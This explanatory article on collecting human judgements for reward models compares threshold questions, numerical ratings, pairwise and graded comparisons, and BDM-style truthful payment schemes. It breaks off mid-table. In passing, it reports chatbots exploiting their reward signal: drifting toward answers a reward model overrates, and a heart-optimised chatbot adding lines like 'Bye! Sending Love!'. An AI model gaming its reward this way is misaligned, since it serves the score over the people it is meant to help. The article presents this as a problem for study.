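# Eliciting human preferences for reward models: threshold questions, numerical ratings and pairwise comparisons

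## What does a reward model learn, and what can raters be asked?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's output and predicts, as a single number, how good people would judge that output to be. Developers train it on the judgements of raters, who look at outputs and answer questions about them. The developers then use its scores to train a second model, usually a chatbot, or to pick the best of several outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because most people can read an answer to a medical question and form an opinion of it, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good answer.

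Developers can ask for that opinion in several ways. They can ask whether an answer meets a certain threshold, ask for a mark out of 100, or show two answers and ask which is better. The same rater gives different information in response to each question.

### From a judgement to a trained system

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) splits the procedure into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and optimising the chatbot. Suppose a user writes, "I take lisinopril for my blood pressure. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" The developers sample two answers from their chatbot. Answer A warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, together with lisinopril, strain the kidneys. It suggests taking paracetamol and asking a pharmacist. Answer B is warmer and shorter, but wrong.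 It says that ibuprofen is fine with most medicines and wishes the user a quick recovery. A rater reads both answers and gives a judgement, which the developers store with the prompt and the answers.

Once developers have collected many thousands of such records, they fit the reward model. They usually take an existing language model and replace its last layer with a small one that outputs a single number, the score (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They then adjust the model's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how much the scores disagree with the raters.

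In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting far from the original chatbot, because strong training for high scores will lead the chatbot to answers that the reward model overrates. No rater sees most of the answers in this step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early experiment with game-playing and robotic agents in which people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The reward model scored the rest, so a flaw in how people were asked can affect the scores of much behavior that no person rated.

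### Four questions about the same two answers

Say the rater privately thinks answer A is worth 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and answer B 30.

| Form | What the rater has to answer | This rater's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold question, with t = 50 | Is this answer worth at least 50? (once for each answer) | Yes for A, no for B |
| Numerical rating | How good is this answer, from 0 to 100? (once for each answer) | 80 for A, 30 for B |
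| Pairwise comparison | Which answer is better? | A |
| Graded comparison | Which is better: slightly, clearly or much? | A is much better |

The word "binary" is ambiguous here because researchers use it for both the threshold question and the pairwise comparison, each of which has two possible answers. Casper and colleagues use "binary preference feedback" to mean a choice between two outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "binary" for feedback that records whether a user leaves a heart on a single output.

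If A were worth only 40, the comparison would still favor A, but both answers would fail the threshold of 50. If B were worth 70, the comparison would again favor A, and both answers would pass. A pairwise comparison therefore doesn't show whether either answer is good. Lambert points out in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the preferred answer is often just the least bad of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong. A threshold question, in turn, doesn't show which of two answers is better when both fall on the same side of the threshold. At t = 50, an answer worth 55 and an answer worth 95 both get a yes.

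### The loss for each form

Write x for the prompt, y for an output, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. For numerical ratings the basic loss is the squared error. If s is the rater's number, then

loss = (s − r(x, y))²

If a rater gives answer A 80 and the model scores it 70, the squared-error loss on that record is 100. When several raters disagree about the same answer, the score with the smallest average loss is the mean of their ratings.

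For threshold questions, let b be 1 if the rater says yes and 0 if the rater says no, and let p(x, y) be the model's output, now a number between 0 and 1. The loss has the same shape:

loss = (b − p(x, y))²

Suppose a share q of raters say yes to this output. The average loss is then (q − p)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on the model, so the best p is q. With one fixed threshold, the model therefore learns what share of raters would put the output above t, not how far above t it lies. Asking at many values of t can recover that distance. Developers often use cross-entropy instead, which is −log p after a yes and −log(1 − p) after a no. Its average is also lowest at p = q. Lambert gives this loss for models that judge solutions to maths problems, where the label is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one.

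Pairwise comparisons need an extra assumption, because the rater never supplies a number or a level that a score could match. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It makes the chance of preferring A to B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

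The function σ, the logistic function, turns any gap d into a probability. A gap of 0 gives one half, and a large positive gap gives nearly 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and the predicted chance of choosing A is about 82%. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chooses A and 1.70 if the rater chooses B. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates who will win. No rater states the size of the gap, which comes from how reliably people choose one answer over the other.

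A graded comparison does contain a statement about size, and developers can use it or throw it away. One way to use it is the scaled Bradley–Terry loss, which multiplies the loss above by the stated strength m, say 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

loss = −m · log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

A mistake about the ibuprofen pair is then penalized three times as heavily as the same mistake about two nearly equal answers. It is also common to discard the strength of preference. In its early work on the Claude chatbot, Anthropic collected comparisons on an eight-point scale but, as Lambert notes, kept only which answer won for training.

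### Ordinal and cardinal information

Ordinal information says which output is better. Cardinal information says by how much, in a unit that means the same thing from one prompt to the next. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, set a demanding test for the second: if one improvement measures 5 and another measures 1, the first must be worth exactly five of the second. An ordinary 1-to-5 scale fails it, since nobody means by a 5 that the answer is five times as good as a 1. Their own proposal is money. They ask for willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, they fit the reward model by squared error on the gap:

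loss = (r(x, better) − r(x, worse) − w)²

Suppose the rater would pay $5 to get medical answer A instead of answer B, and 20 cents for a smoother version of a birthday poem. Pairwise comparisons would record one win for each. The amounts also show that the rater values the medical fix 25 times as much as the smoother poem.

The other forms fall in between. A graded comparison separates "much better" from "slightly better" but doesn't give either a fixed size, so "much better" about a poem and "much better" about a drug interaction look the same in the data. A numerical rating is cardinal only if the rater uses the scale evenly, which is hard to do. A threshold question establishes only whether an output is above or below t, but the scale stays the same across prompts, provided t means something definite to the rater.

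Comparisons have no such fixed point. Adding 10 to both scores in the example makes them 12 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5, so the predicted probability and the loss stay the same. Liu and colleagues make the general point that only differences in reward are identifiable from pairwise data. The constant can also vary between prompts, because both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer about ibuprofen and subtracting 3 from the score of every birthday poem would fit all the comparisons equally well. A trained network will give scores at some level for each prompt, but the comparisons do not determine that level.

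This is harmless when a developer wants the best of eight answers to one question, because only the differences among their scores matter. It is also harmless in reinforcement learning, since a constant that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to the score of every reply. It becomes a problem when someone reads the raw score as a grade, for instance by withholding every answer that scores below 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns against treating the raw score of a comparison-trained model as an absolute utility. Ratings and threshold answers do fix the level of the score, because the rater judges each output against the scale rather than against another output.

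### How comparison became the usual question

Researchers had trained agents on human ratings and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in 2017, using comparisons. Their raters watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds per pair. The team reported that people found comparing easier than scoring in some domains, and that comparisons were equally useful for learning what people wanted, a finding based partly on their own test of the two methods. Language-model researchers adopted the format. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) released 64,832 comparisons of summaries and reserved numerical scores for evaluation. Convenience has helped keep comparisons in use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they are simple and fit naturally with probabilistic models of choice.

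Human-feedback datasets published in 2025 and 2026 mostly still use some form of comparison. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries who picked their preferred answer from a small set. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (Suh and Chang, 2026) uses conversations from a 2025 release of votes on Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Arena has offered a tie button, as did the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), whose 87 participants used it in 148 of 821 usable judgements (18%).

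*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the main recent example of graded comparison. More than 6,400 people judged pairs of responses on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better than Response 2" to the reverse. The scale had no middle option, though a rater could declare both responses invalid. Three to five people judged each pair, and the team averaged the three judgements that agreed best. Some of the 40,476 pairs still averaged to a tie, and the team left those out of reward-model training, which used the scaled Bradley–Terry loss.

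Numerical ratings are collected less often, and even then they may be converted into comparisons. For the 2024 PRISM dataset, 1,500 people rated answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" without seeing the underlying 1–100 score. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained chatbots on those ratings by turning them into pairs of a preferred and a less preferred answer. They also followed up with 530 of the same people and, unusually, collected choices, rankings, 0–100 ratings and willingness to pay side by side. Whitfill and Slocum's CardinalPrefs contains more than 25,000 willingness-to-pay judgements, all from five people.

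None of these datasets was collected by asking raters a threshold question with a stated amount t. The closest widely used equivalent is the reaction button. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million responses from Meta's AI chatbot, labelling each 1 if the user had left a heart and 0 otherwise. Users leave hearts on about 0.1% of messages, so the team raised the share to 10% for training. The heart button is a poor threshold question because each user has their own unknown bar for leaving a heart, and a 0 can mean either that the user disliked the answer or that they never thought of reacting. Heavy optimisation for hearts also led the chatbot to end with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

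It is harder to find out what the large laboratories ask their paid raters. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. But Bradley–Terry reward models are still in commercial use. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot system trained with reinforcement learning that is guided by the scores of one.

### What to judge the forms by

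Question formats can be compared by how much information each answer carries. A yes or no, like a choice between two outputs, carries at most one bit, a six-step graded comparison at most 2.6 bits, and a rating from 0 to 100 at most 6.7. A careless rating may still carry less information than a careful yes or no. Casper and colleagues describe a trade-off between how rich feedback is and how easily people can give it, and they count numerical scores as more demanding than comparisons. The extra time can be small, though. Whitfill and Slocum's raters informally reported that adding a willingness to pay made each judgement take 6–10% longer.

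Raters' incentives can also distort their answers. Developers often pay per item, which rewards speed, and the dollar figures in CardinalPrefs are hypothetical, so raters lose nothing by exaggerating. Some combinations of question and payment make the truthful answer the one that benefits the rater most, and a question format that allows this has an advantage over one that relies on goodwill. Even an honest rater may not know the answer, such as whether ibuprofen interacts with lisinopril. A forced choice doesn't record that uncertainty, and a rating of 50 could mean "mediocre" or "no idea". Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equally good, which they recorded as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case they dropped the pair.

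Developers ultimately care about the quality of the reward model and of the chatbot trained with it, but this is hard to measure fairly. A standard check is the share of held-out pairwise comparisons that the reward model gets right. This depends only on which answer in each pair the model scores higher, so a model trained on ratings or threshold answers could estimate more accurately how good each answer is without doing any better on the test.

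## How can yes-or-no answers reveal a number, and when is the truth the best answer?

A threshold question with a fixed threshold sorts outputs into two groups. If the threshold varies randomly between questions, the share of yes answers can serve as a numerical rating, and a developer can pay for the answers in a way that makes answering truthfully the rater's best choice. Both ideas go back to the BDM mechanism, which Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964 as a way to measure how much something is worth to a person.

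### From a stated price to a yes or no

In the usual form of BDM, a person states the most they would pay for something, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the person buys at the drawn price. Otherwise, there is no sale. The stated amount affects whether the person buys, but not the price they pay. Someone who would pay $6 but says $4 saves nothing if the drawn price is $3, and misses a purchase they wanted if it is $5.

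Experimenters often find the BDM mechanism hard to explain. Healy (2020), in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*, recommends presenting it as a long list of choices. The first choice is between a cheeseburger and one cent, the second is between a cheeseburger and two cents, and so on up to $20, which makes 2,000 questions. The experimenter picks one question at random and hands over whatever the person chose in it. To save time, the person only names the amount at which they would switch from the burger to the money, and the experimenter uses it to fill in the answers. This switch point serves as the stated price.

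A developer can also ask just one row of the list as a yes-or-no question. The developer draws t at random, shows the rater the output and t, and asks whether the output is worth at least t. If the rater says yes, they get the output, which is worth v to them, and if they say no, they get t. The rater only has to compare the output with a given number instead of coming up with one.

### Why the truthful answer is best

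Measure v and t in dollars and take any value of t.

- If t is below v, a yes brings v and a no brings only t, so a false no costs the rater v − t.
- If t is above v, a no brings t and a yes brings only v, so a false yes costs t − v.
- If t equals v, the two answers are worth the same.

A rater who says yes exactly when v is at least t therefore gets the larger of v and t on every draw. No other way of answering can do better on any draw, because the rater always gets either v or t.

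The argument doesn't depend on the odds of the different thresholds. It holds whether the rater is cautious or likes risk, and even if they have no idea how the developer draws t. Healy states its one assumption about the rater, which economists call monotonicity. A person doesn't choose a gamble over another that is at least as good for every possible draw and better for some.

### What a small lie costs

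The argument establishes that lying never pays, but it leaves open how much a lie costs. Suppose the developer draws t evenly from 0 to 1, and the rater answers as if the output were worth m instead of v. With probability m the threshold comes out at or below m, the rater says yes and gets v. With probability 1 − m the rater says no and gets t, which averages (1 + m)/2 on those draws. The expected payoff is

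payoff(m) = m·v + (1 − m)(1 + m)/2 = m·v + (1 − m²)/2

Setting m = v gives the payoff from the truth, (1 + v²)/2. For an output worth 60 cents, that is 68 cents. A rater who acts as if it were worth 80 cents expects 0.48 + 0.18, or 66 cents. Exaggerating by a third has cost 2 cents. In general, if d is the size of the misstatement,

loss = (1 + v²)/2 − payoff(m) = (m − v)²/2 = d²/2

The loss is small because a lie matters only when t lands between v and m. This happens with probability d, and the average cost is then d/2, so misstating the value by 10 cents costs half a cent on average.

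BDM gives people little incentive to bid precisely, which is a serious objection to it as a practical tool. Lusk, Alexander and Rousu (2004), in *Designing Experimental Auctions for Marketing Research*, calculated that when prices are drawn evenly between $0 and $10, bidding $2 too high or too low loses 20 cents on average, whether the good is worth $2, $5 or $8 to the bidder. Working out exactly what something is worth takes effort, and many people would reasonably not bother for 20 cents. In an experiment by Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, only 5% to 13% of participants named a payoff-maximising price for an object whose value they had been told, though this may reflect misunderstanding as well as indifference.

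Lusk and colleagues suggest drawing prices from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the person's likely value. More draws then fall where a lie can change the outcome, so a misstatement costs the person 70–80% more. The loss is still small, rising from 20 cents to about 35. Healy makes a similar suggestion but warns that uneven odds are harder to explain.

The harm from these small losses depends on what else influences the rater's answers. Careless errors in both directions largely cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias in one direction does not. Suppose the top of the threshold scale is worth S dollars, d is the misstatement as a fraction of that scale, and the rater gets a small satisfaction from being generous, worth k·d dollars. The rater then weighs k·d against a loss of S·d²/2, and the best choice is to overstate by d = k/S. If k is 10 cents and S is $1, the rater overstates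 by a tenth of the scale. If S is $10, the overstatement is a hundredth. Almost any outside motive will therefore shift the answers a little, and raising the stakes reduces the shift in proportion.

### Getting the value back from zeros and ones

One yes says only that v is at least t. But when t is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls at or below v is v itself. Record a yes as b = 1 and a no as b = 0, and for a truthful rater

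average of b = P(t ≤ v) = v

The rater who thinks answer A about ibuprofen is worth 0.8 and answer B 0.3 will say yes to A on 80% of threshold draws and to B on 30%. If the threshold were fixed at 0.5, the rater would always say yes to A and no to B, and would do the same for a pair worth 0.51 and 0.49.

The squared-error training loss doesn't need to change. As with a fixed threshold, it is smallest when the reward model's output p equals the average answer, which is now v. The model therefore learns a cardinal value, in whatever unit the developer used for t, from labels that are all 0 or 1. Training doesn't require a record of which threshold went with which answer. If raters disagree about an output, the best p is the mean of their values, just as it would be if each rater had reported v directly.

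An output does not need hundreds of answers of its own, because a network trained on many outputs combines what it learns from similar ones. Each yes-or-no label is still very noisy, and how many are needed to match a numerical rating is a separate question.

The range of thresholds has to cover the values. If t never goes above $1, outputs worth $1.50 and $4 both get a yes every time, and the model will score both at the top of the scale. The even spread of t matters too, because with uneven odds the average answer equals the chance that t falls at or below v, which is no longer v. A developer who follows Lusk and colleagues and concentrates the thresholds in the middle has to correct for this, for example by dividing each label b by f(t), the probability density of the threshold that the rater saw. The average of b/f(t) is then the integral of f(t)/f(t) from 0 to v, which is v again. This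 correction works only if every threshold between 0 and 1 has some chance of coming up. It also gives a yes to a rare threshold a very large weight, so the labels may become noisier. Drawing the thresholds evenly gives cleaner data, but the incentives are weaker.

### Paying in chances of winning a prize

A developer can also compare the output with a chance of winning a prize. Healy describes a version in which the alternative is a chance t of winning $20. The questions then ask whether you would rather have the cheeseburger or a 1% chance of $20, the cheeseburger or a 2% chance, and so on.

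Expected utility is the standard theory in which people weigh each outcome's utility by its probability. Under this theory, if $0 has utility 0 and $20 has utility 1, a person is indifferent when the burger's utility equals t, so the switch point measures the burger's utility on that scale rather than its price. Suppose a risk-averse rater, whose utility for an amount x is the square root of x/20, values an answer as much as $5. In the money version, with thresholds from $0 to $20, they switch a quarter of the way up. In the prize version, they switch at the square root of 5/20, or halfway up. Both reports are truthful, but the prize version's number also reflects the rater's dislike of risk. A risk-neutral rater with the same $5 value would have given 0.25 in the prize version.

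A rater's attitude to risk doesn't affect the best answer if both answers offer a chance of the same prize. Suppose a panel of pharmacists will later score the ibuprofen answer between 0 and 1. If the rater says yes, they win $20 with a probability equal to the panel's score. If they say no, they win $20 with probability t. The only possible outcomes are $20 and nothing, so timid and reckless raters both want to make $20 as likely as possible. If the rater expects a score of 0.6, answering truthfully wins the prize 68% of the time, while answering as if they expected 0.8 wins it 66% of the time.

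Pęski and Stewart (2026), in *Nondistortionary Belief Elicitation*, use this construction for questions about any quantity that can be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues (2014) use the same idea in *Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions with Binary Lotteries*. They paid participants in lottery chances because, in theory, people then report truthfully whatever their attitude to risk. However, the resulting number is a forecast of the panel's score rather than a measure of how much the rater likes the answer.

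### What has to hold for the truth to be best

The rater must actually receive the output after a yes and t after a no, and the rater's answers must not influence which t comes up. If the rater answers many questions, the developer should draw one at random and pay out only on that one. Since v is whatever a yes is worth to the rater, the developer learns the intended value only if the payoff from a yes reflects it.

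Lusk and colleagues cite an analysis of 29 studies in which people overstated their willingness to pay by a factor of about 3 on average when asked hypothetically. The hypothetical dollar amounts in CardinalPrefs may be inflated too. If every amount were three times too high, the ratios between them would still be right, but people may not exaggerate the value of a medical answer and a birthday poem by the same factor.

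Paying for only one question matters because a reward's value can depend on what else the person receives. Healy (2026), in *The Theory of Incentive Compatible Experiments*, takes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man on a hot day likes a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once he has been promised the swim, his choice between the shower and the beer no longer reveals which he prefers, because he is choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Similarly, a rater who has already earned one good chatbot answer about ibuprofen would get very little from a second, and so would have a reason to say no to it and take the money. Risk can distort choices too. A page from Ohio State University describes a risk-averse person who chooses several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. If every choice counts, they might take the stocks every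 time, because a portfolio of several stocks can be quite safe.

Paying for one randomly drawn question avoids these problems. Suppose a rater answers six questions, the developer rolls a die to decide which one pays, and the rater lies on the third. The lie matters only if the die shows a three, and then the rater gets the thing they like less. In *Incentives in Experiments*, Healy, Azrieli and Chambers proved that if monotonicity is the only assumption about people, paying for one random question is essentially the only way to pay that makes the truth the best answer. Experimenters had not settled on this method. In Healy's count of 59 experiments, as of 2011, 18 paid for every decision and 8 paid for one at random.

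### When the next threshold depends on the last answer

Random thresholds waste questions. If a rater has said that an answer is worth at least 0.5, asking whether it is worth at least 0.2 adds nothing, so a developer would naturally ask about 0.75 next. This binary search can place the rater's value among seven thresholds in three questions, and among 127 in seven. But it also gives the rater a way to influence t.

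*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) works through a case with seven possible amounts and a person whose true value is the third. We can set the amounts at 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 7/8, so that v = 0.375, and assume the developer pays for one of the three questions, chosen at random.

| | Thresholds the rater meets | What the rater would receive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
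| Truthful, v = 0.375 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.375 | 0.5, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.417 |
| Acting as if v = 0.625 | 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.375, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.583 |

The lying rater loses a little on the first question, where a false yes brings an output worth 0.375 instead of 0.5. The developer then offers larger amounts on the next two questions, and the rater accepts them. Exaggerating raises the expected payoff by 40%, so the incentive to lie is far larger than the 2-cent incentive to tell the truth under random thresholds.

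Raising the threshold step by step until the rater prefers the money has the same weakness. At the true value, the rater is indifferent between the output and t, so the rater loses nothing by waiting one more step and may get more money.

Echenique and Prasad allow the lie and correct for it. The experimenter makes the chance of receiving the final amount fall steeply as that amount rises. Under some assumptions about people's utilities, a person whose true value is one of the listed amounts then overstates it by exactly one step, and the experimenter can work out anyone's true value from their report to within one step either way. They argue that the method also works with halving, since the payment depends only on the last question. Halving reduces the number of questions to the order of log(1/ε) for an accuracy of ε.

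The chances have to fall very steeply, though. With ten steps and a utility equal to the amount of money, their condition requires each chance to be less than about one-twentieth of the one before. By the fifth step, the rater would receive the amount less than once in 160,000 times. A rater who understands the rules will still overshoot by exactly one step, but so little money is at stake that few raters would notice it.

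In lecture notes, Healy proposes a simpler repair: pay raters as if they had answered a fixed list of questions. Before the session starts, the developer draws the paying threshold from the full list and keeps it secret. The rater answers three or seven adaptive questions, which together reveal a switch point, and the developer pays according to what that switch point implies for the secret threshold. A rater who lies only reports the wrong switch point and can't change the threshold, so the ordinary BDM proof applies. Healy knows of only one experiment that has used the method. For collecting reward-model data, this seems the better of the two repairs, since it keeps the speed of the search and doesn't require the developer to guess how cleverly raters will exaggerate. However, raters must trust that the developer drew the threshold beforehand.

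A developer can instead tailor thresholds to an output by using a prediction of its value that doesn't depend on the rater's own answers. If the prediction comes from other raters' answers, those raters may have their own reasons to influence it.

Adaptive questions are attractive enough that researchers sometimes assume people answer them truthfully. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study AI deployments that go ahead only if every stakeholder accepts them. Their algorithm proposes a mix of options, such as sending 90% of traffic to a powerful model and 10% to a safer one, and each stakeholder says only whether the mix meets their own minimum standard. The algorithm uses the replies to choose the next proposal. The researchers assume that stakeholders accept a mix exactly when it meets their standard. A real compliance team that found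 a mix acceptable but wanted a safer one could reject it and wait for the next proposal.

### People for whom BDM may not be truthful

BDM can also fail in theory when t is properly random. Karni and Safra (1987), in *Preference Reversal and the Observability of Preferences by Experimental Methods*, looked at experiments that used the procedure to find what a lottery is worth to a person in cash. They proved that the procedure finds this value if and only if the person's preferences follow expected utility, which many people's choices do not.

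An example in Healy's notes shows why someone might not answer truthfully. A gamble pays $3 or nothing with equal chances. A person prefers $2 to the gamble, and the gamble to $1. The experimenter asks them to choose between the gamble and $1, and between the gamble and $2, and will pay out one of the two choices at random. Truthful answers give a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3. If the person falsely chooses $1 over the gamble, they get $1 or $2 with equal chances. Someone who puts a great deal of weight on the worst outcome may prefer to lie, because lying guarantees them at least $1.

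That person has merged the random draw and the gamble into one gamble and judged it as a whole. Karni and Safra assumed that everyone does this. Healy points out that the trouble comes from merging the two stages and also violating expected utility. A person who considers each question separately, asking only what they would want if that one paid, answers truthfully even if their choices violate expected utility. Healy also reports a 2007 experiment by Halevy with bets on four urns. Only 17% of participants valued the two-stage bets as if they had merged the stages, and only 1% did so while also disliking unknown odds, which is the combination that would worry an experimenter. This reassurance is a little circular, because Halevy measured the values with BDM and paid for all four.

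Horowitz (2006), in *The Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism is not necessarily incentive compatible, even for non-random goods*, extended the doubt to ordinary goods with nothing uncertain about them. Tymula, Woelbert and Glimcher (2013), in *Flexible valuations for consumer goods as measured by the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism*, explain the reasoning. A person naming a price doesn't know whether they will get the good or what it will cost. If they dislike disappointment, or judge a price against the one they expected, their satisfaction depends on the whole distribution of prices, so their best bid may not be what the good is worth to them.

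Tymula and colleagues also looked for the effect. They had 27 people bid for a backpack, an iPod and a pair of headphones over about 140 rounds each, and admitted only people who had answered every comprehension question correctly. In each round they announced one price that had a 51% chance of being drawn, while the other 49 prices had a 1% chance each. The announced price should have made no difference to the bids. Across all rounds, bids rose by 9 cents for each $1 rise in the announced price, but by 41 cents when that price was within $3.35 of the person's usual bid for that good. The effect didn't fade with practice. It casts doubt on the advice to concentrate prices around a person's likely value. A peak there gives the strongest incentive to bid truthfully, but it also pulls bids the most, whereas an even spread of thresholds has no peak to pull them.

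The yes-or-no version avoids part of this problem because the rater sees t before answering, which leaves no uncertainty about the price. If the developer asks each person a single question and pays for it, the answer is just a choice between the output and t, and Healy's notes show that truthfulness then needs no assumption about attitudes to risk. Paid raters usually answer hundreds of questions, which brings back the random draw and the need to assume monotonicity. Asking the questions one at a time probably still helps. In a 2018 experiment that Healy recounts, he and Brown found that people didn't report truthfully when they saw all the choices in a list on one screen, but did when each choice appeared on its own screen in random order.

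### What could a rater of chatbot answers win or lose?

A rater has to read a chatbot's answer to judge it, so the answer can't then be withheld the way a cheeseburger can. If a yes means "you get this answer" and a no means "you get 40 cents", a rater who has just read the answer should say no and take the money.

Some outputs can be withheld. A developer could show a preview of an illustration, a finished program or a travel booking that the rater had asked for, then deliver the full version after a yes or pay t after a no. The rater could also choose between a month's access to a new version of the chatbot and a sum of money. This measures what the system is worth to that person, but not the value of any one answer. In all these cases, v is the rater's own value. A rater who knows nothing about drug interactions might give up 50 cents for answer B, which is warm but wrong, and BDM would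 record that choice.

Developers often hire raters to apply written guidelines rather than to report how much they themselves value an output. The guidelines might require a low mark for any medical answer that omits a dangerous interaction. Rewarding such a rater with the output itself would be counterproductive, because it would encourage them to follow their own taste over the guidelines. The payoff from a yes has to depend on the mark the answer deserves under the guidelines, and someone other than the rater has to determine that mark.

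The panel of pharmacists is one solution. The developer has experts score a small random sample of outputs under the guidelines, and rewards raters for their answers on those outputs with chances to win a prize. As long as raters can't tell which outputs are in the sample, the truthful answer is best on all of them. The rater's report is then a forecast of the experts' score. The method works only where experts can determine the correct answer. Healy cautions that the experimenter must be able to observe the event and prove to participants whether it happened, and says he knows of no strictly truthful method for events that nobody can check. A panel can establish whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, but its score for a birthday poem is only an opinion. The developer can still base rewards on that score if the guidelines are meant to capture the panel's opinion.

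The prize may be too small to make raters read carefully. A rater who doesn't read can still answer as if every output had the average value, and by the d²/2 formula this loses half the variance of the values on average. If outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the loss is 1/24 of the prize, or 83 cents for a prize of $20. If only one question in a hundred pays, reading carefully earns the rater less than a cent per question. At a wage of $20 an hour, a minute of reading costs 33 cents. The developer would need a prize of about $800, more frequent payment, or another way to make sure raters read. Healy notes that paying only one participant out of a group is just as truthful in theory, but it weakens the incentive in the same way.

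Extra payments can also distort raters' answers. Suppose a developer asks a rater to pick the answer that the panel will prefer, and then pays for an accurate estimate of how likely the pick is to be right. Pęski and Stewart describe how this can backfire in multiple-choice tests: a person who isn't sure which option is correct, but is sure that one of them is wrong, can choose the wrong one on purpose and earn the second payment by accurately reporting that it is almost certainly wrong. Pęski and Stewart find that the distortion disappears if the second payment, like the first, rises with the chance that the choice was right. In tests of this kind, a developer can safely ask raters what payoff they expect from their choice, but not how likely they are to score above some cutoff over the whole test.

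Most of this disappears when raters get a flat fee. Every answer then pays the same, so a rater can't do better than telling the truth, which makes a flat fee a truthful mechanism in the weakest sense. But the rater also loses nothing by lying. Healy insists on the strict version, in which lying must leave the rater worse off, because the experimenter wants to learn what people really prefer. Once reading takes effort, a rater on a flat fee does better by giving the quickest answer than the honest one.

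The arithmetic of random thresholds doesn't depend on payment, however. If raters answer honestly out of conscientiousness, or because a supervisor checks their work, the average answer still equals v and squared-error training still recovers it. Any guidelines the raters follow also have to define what a value of 0.6 means, since money no longer sets the scale. A flat-fee rater who says yes to everything will give every output a value of 1, but the developer can spot this because an honest rater says yes less often as t goes up.

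## What do pairwise comparisons leave out?

Pairwise comparisons let the developer learn which of two answers a rater thinks is better, but not how much better. This matters most when a chatbot can improve on one prompt only by getting worse on another. Threshold questions only work if raters agree on what a value of 0.6 means, but pairwise comparisons don't require this because the rater only has to pick the better answer.

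### The case for comparisons

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on game-playing and robotic agents, argued for comparisons in *Optimizing with comparisons*, on the website Arbital. He imagined rating a system's action on a fixed scale, and it felt very hard. His judgement depended on what the system was capable of and what else it could have done, and he often had no absolute sense of how good an option was. A rater may not know whether a medical answer that omits one rare side effect deserves 0.7 or 0.85, but can see at once that it is better than an answer that omits the common ones.

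Ratings also have to be sensitive and consistent. If a slightly better answer gets the same score, training does nothing to encourage the improvement, so the rater has to distinguish an answer that deserves 0.81 from one that deserves 0.82. But the rater may score the two answers days apart, and if their standards drift by 0.05 between them, the drift will hide the difference. In a comparison, the rater judges both answers at the same time and by the same standards. Christiano expected comparisons to help most early in training, when all the outputs are bad.

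Christiano was also content to discard the strength of each preference. If a rater's choices are consistent, training on wins and losses leads towards the option that beats all the others. If the choices form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, training will converge on a mixture of options, if it converges at all. No alternative reliably outperforms any option in the mixture, and he thought that was good enough for most purposes.

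*Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) supports his view with a mathematical result. It assumes that people rate items on a coarse scale and that each person has their own unknown cut-offs, so one person's 4 may be another's 3. Under these assumptions, ranking the items takes more ratings than comparisons, even if nobody makes a mistake. The result doesn't cover continuous scales, where some earlier researchers had found that ratings worked better. It also assumes that the goal is a ranking, and developers may need more than that.

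### A theorem about choosing between chatbots

Whitfill and Slocum proved that ordinary comparisons, however many are collected, cannot always identify the best chatbot. In their example, one chatbot corrects a dangerous medical error and another makes two small improvements in style. The table also includes a second developer, who runs a writing tool and hardly cares about medical questions.

| Prompt | Better chatbot | Value of the difference to a health developer | Value to a writing-tool developer |
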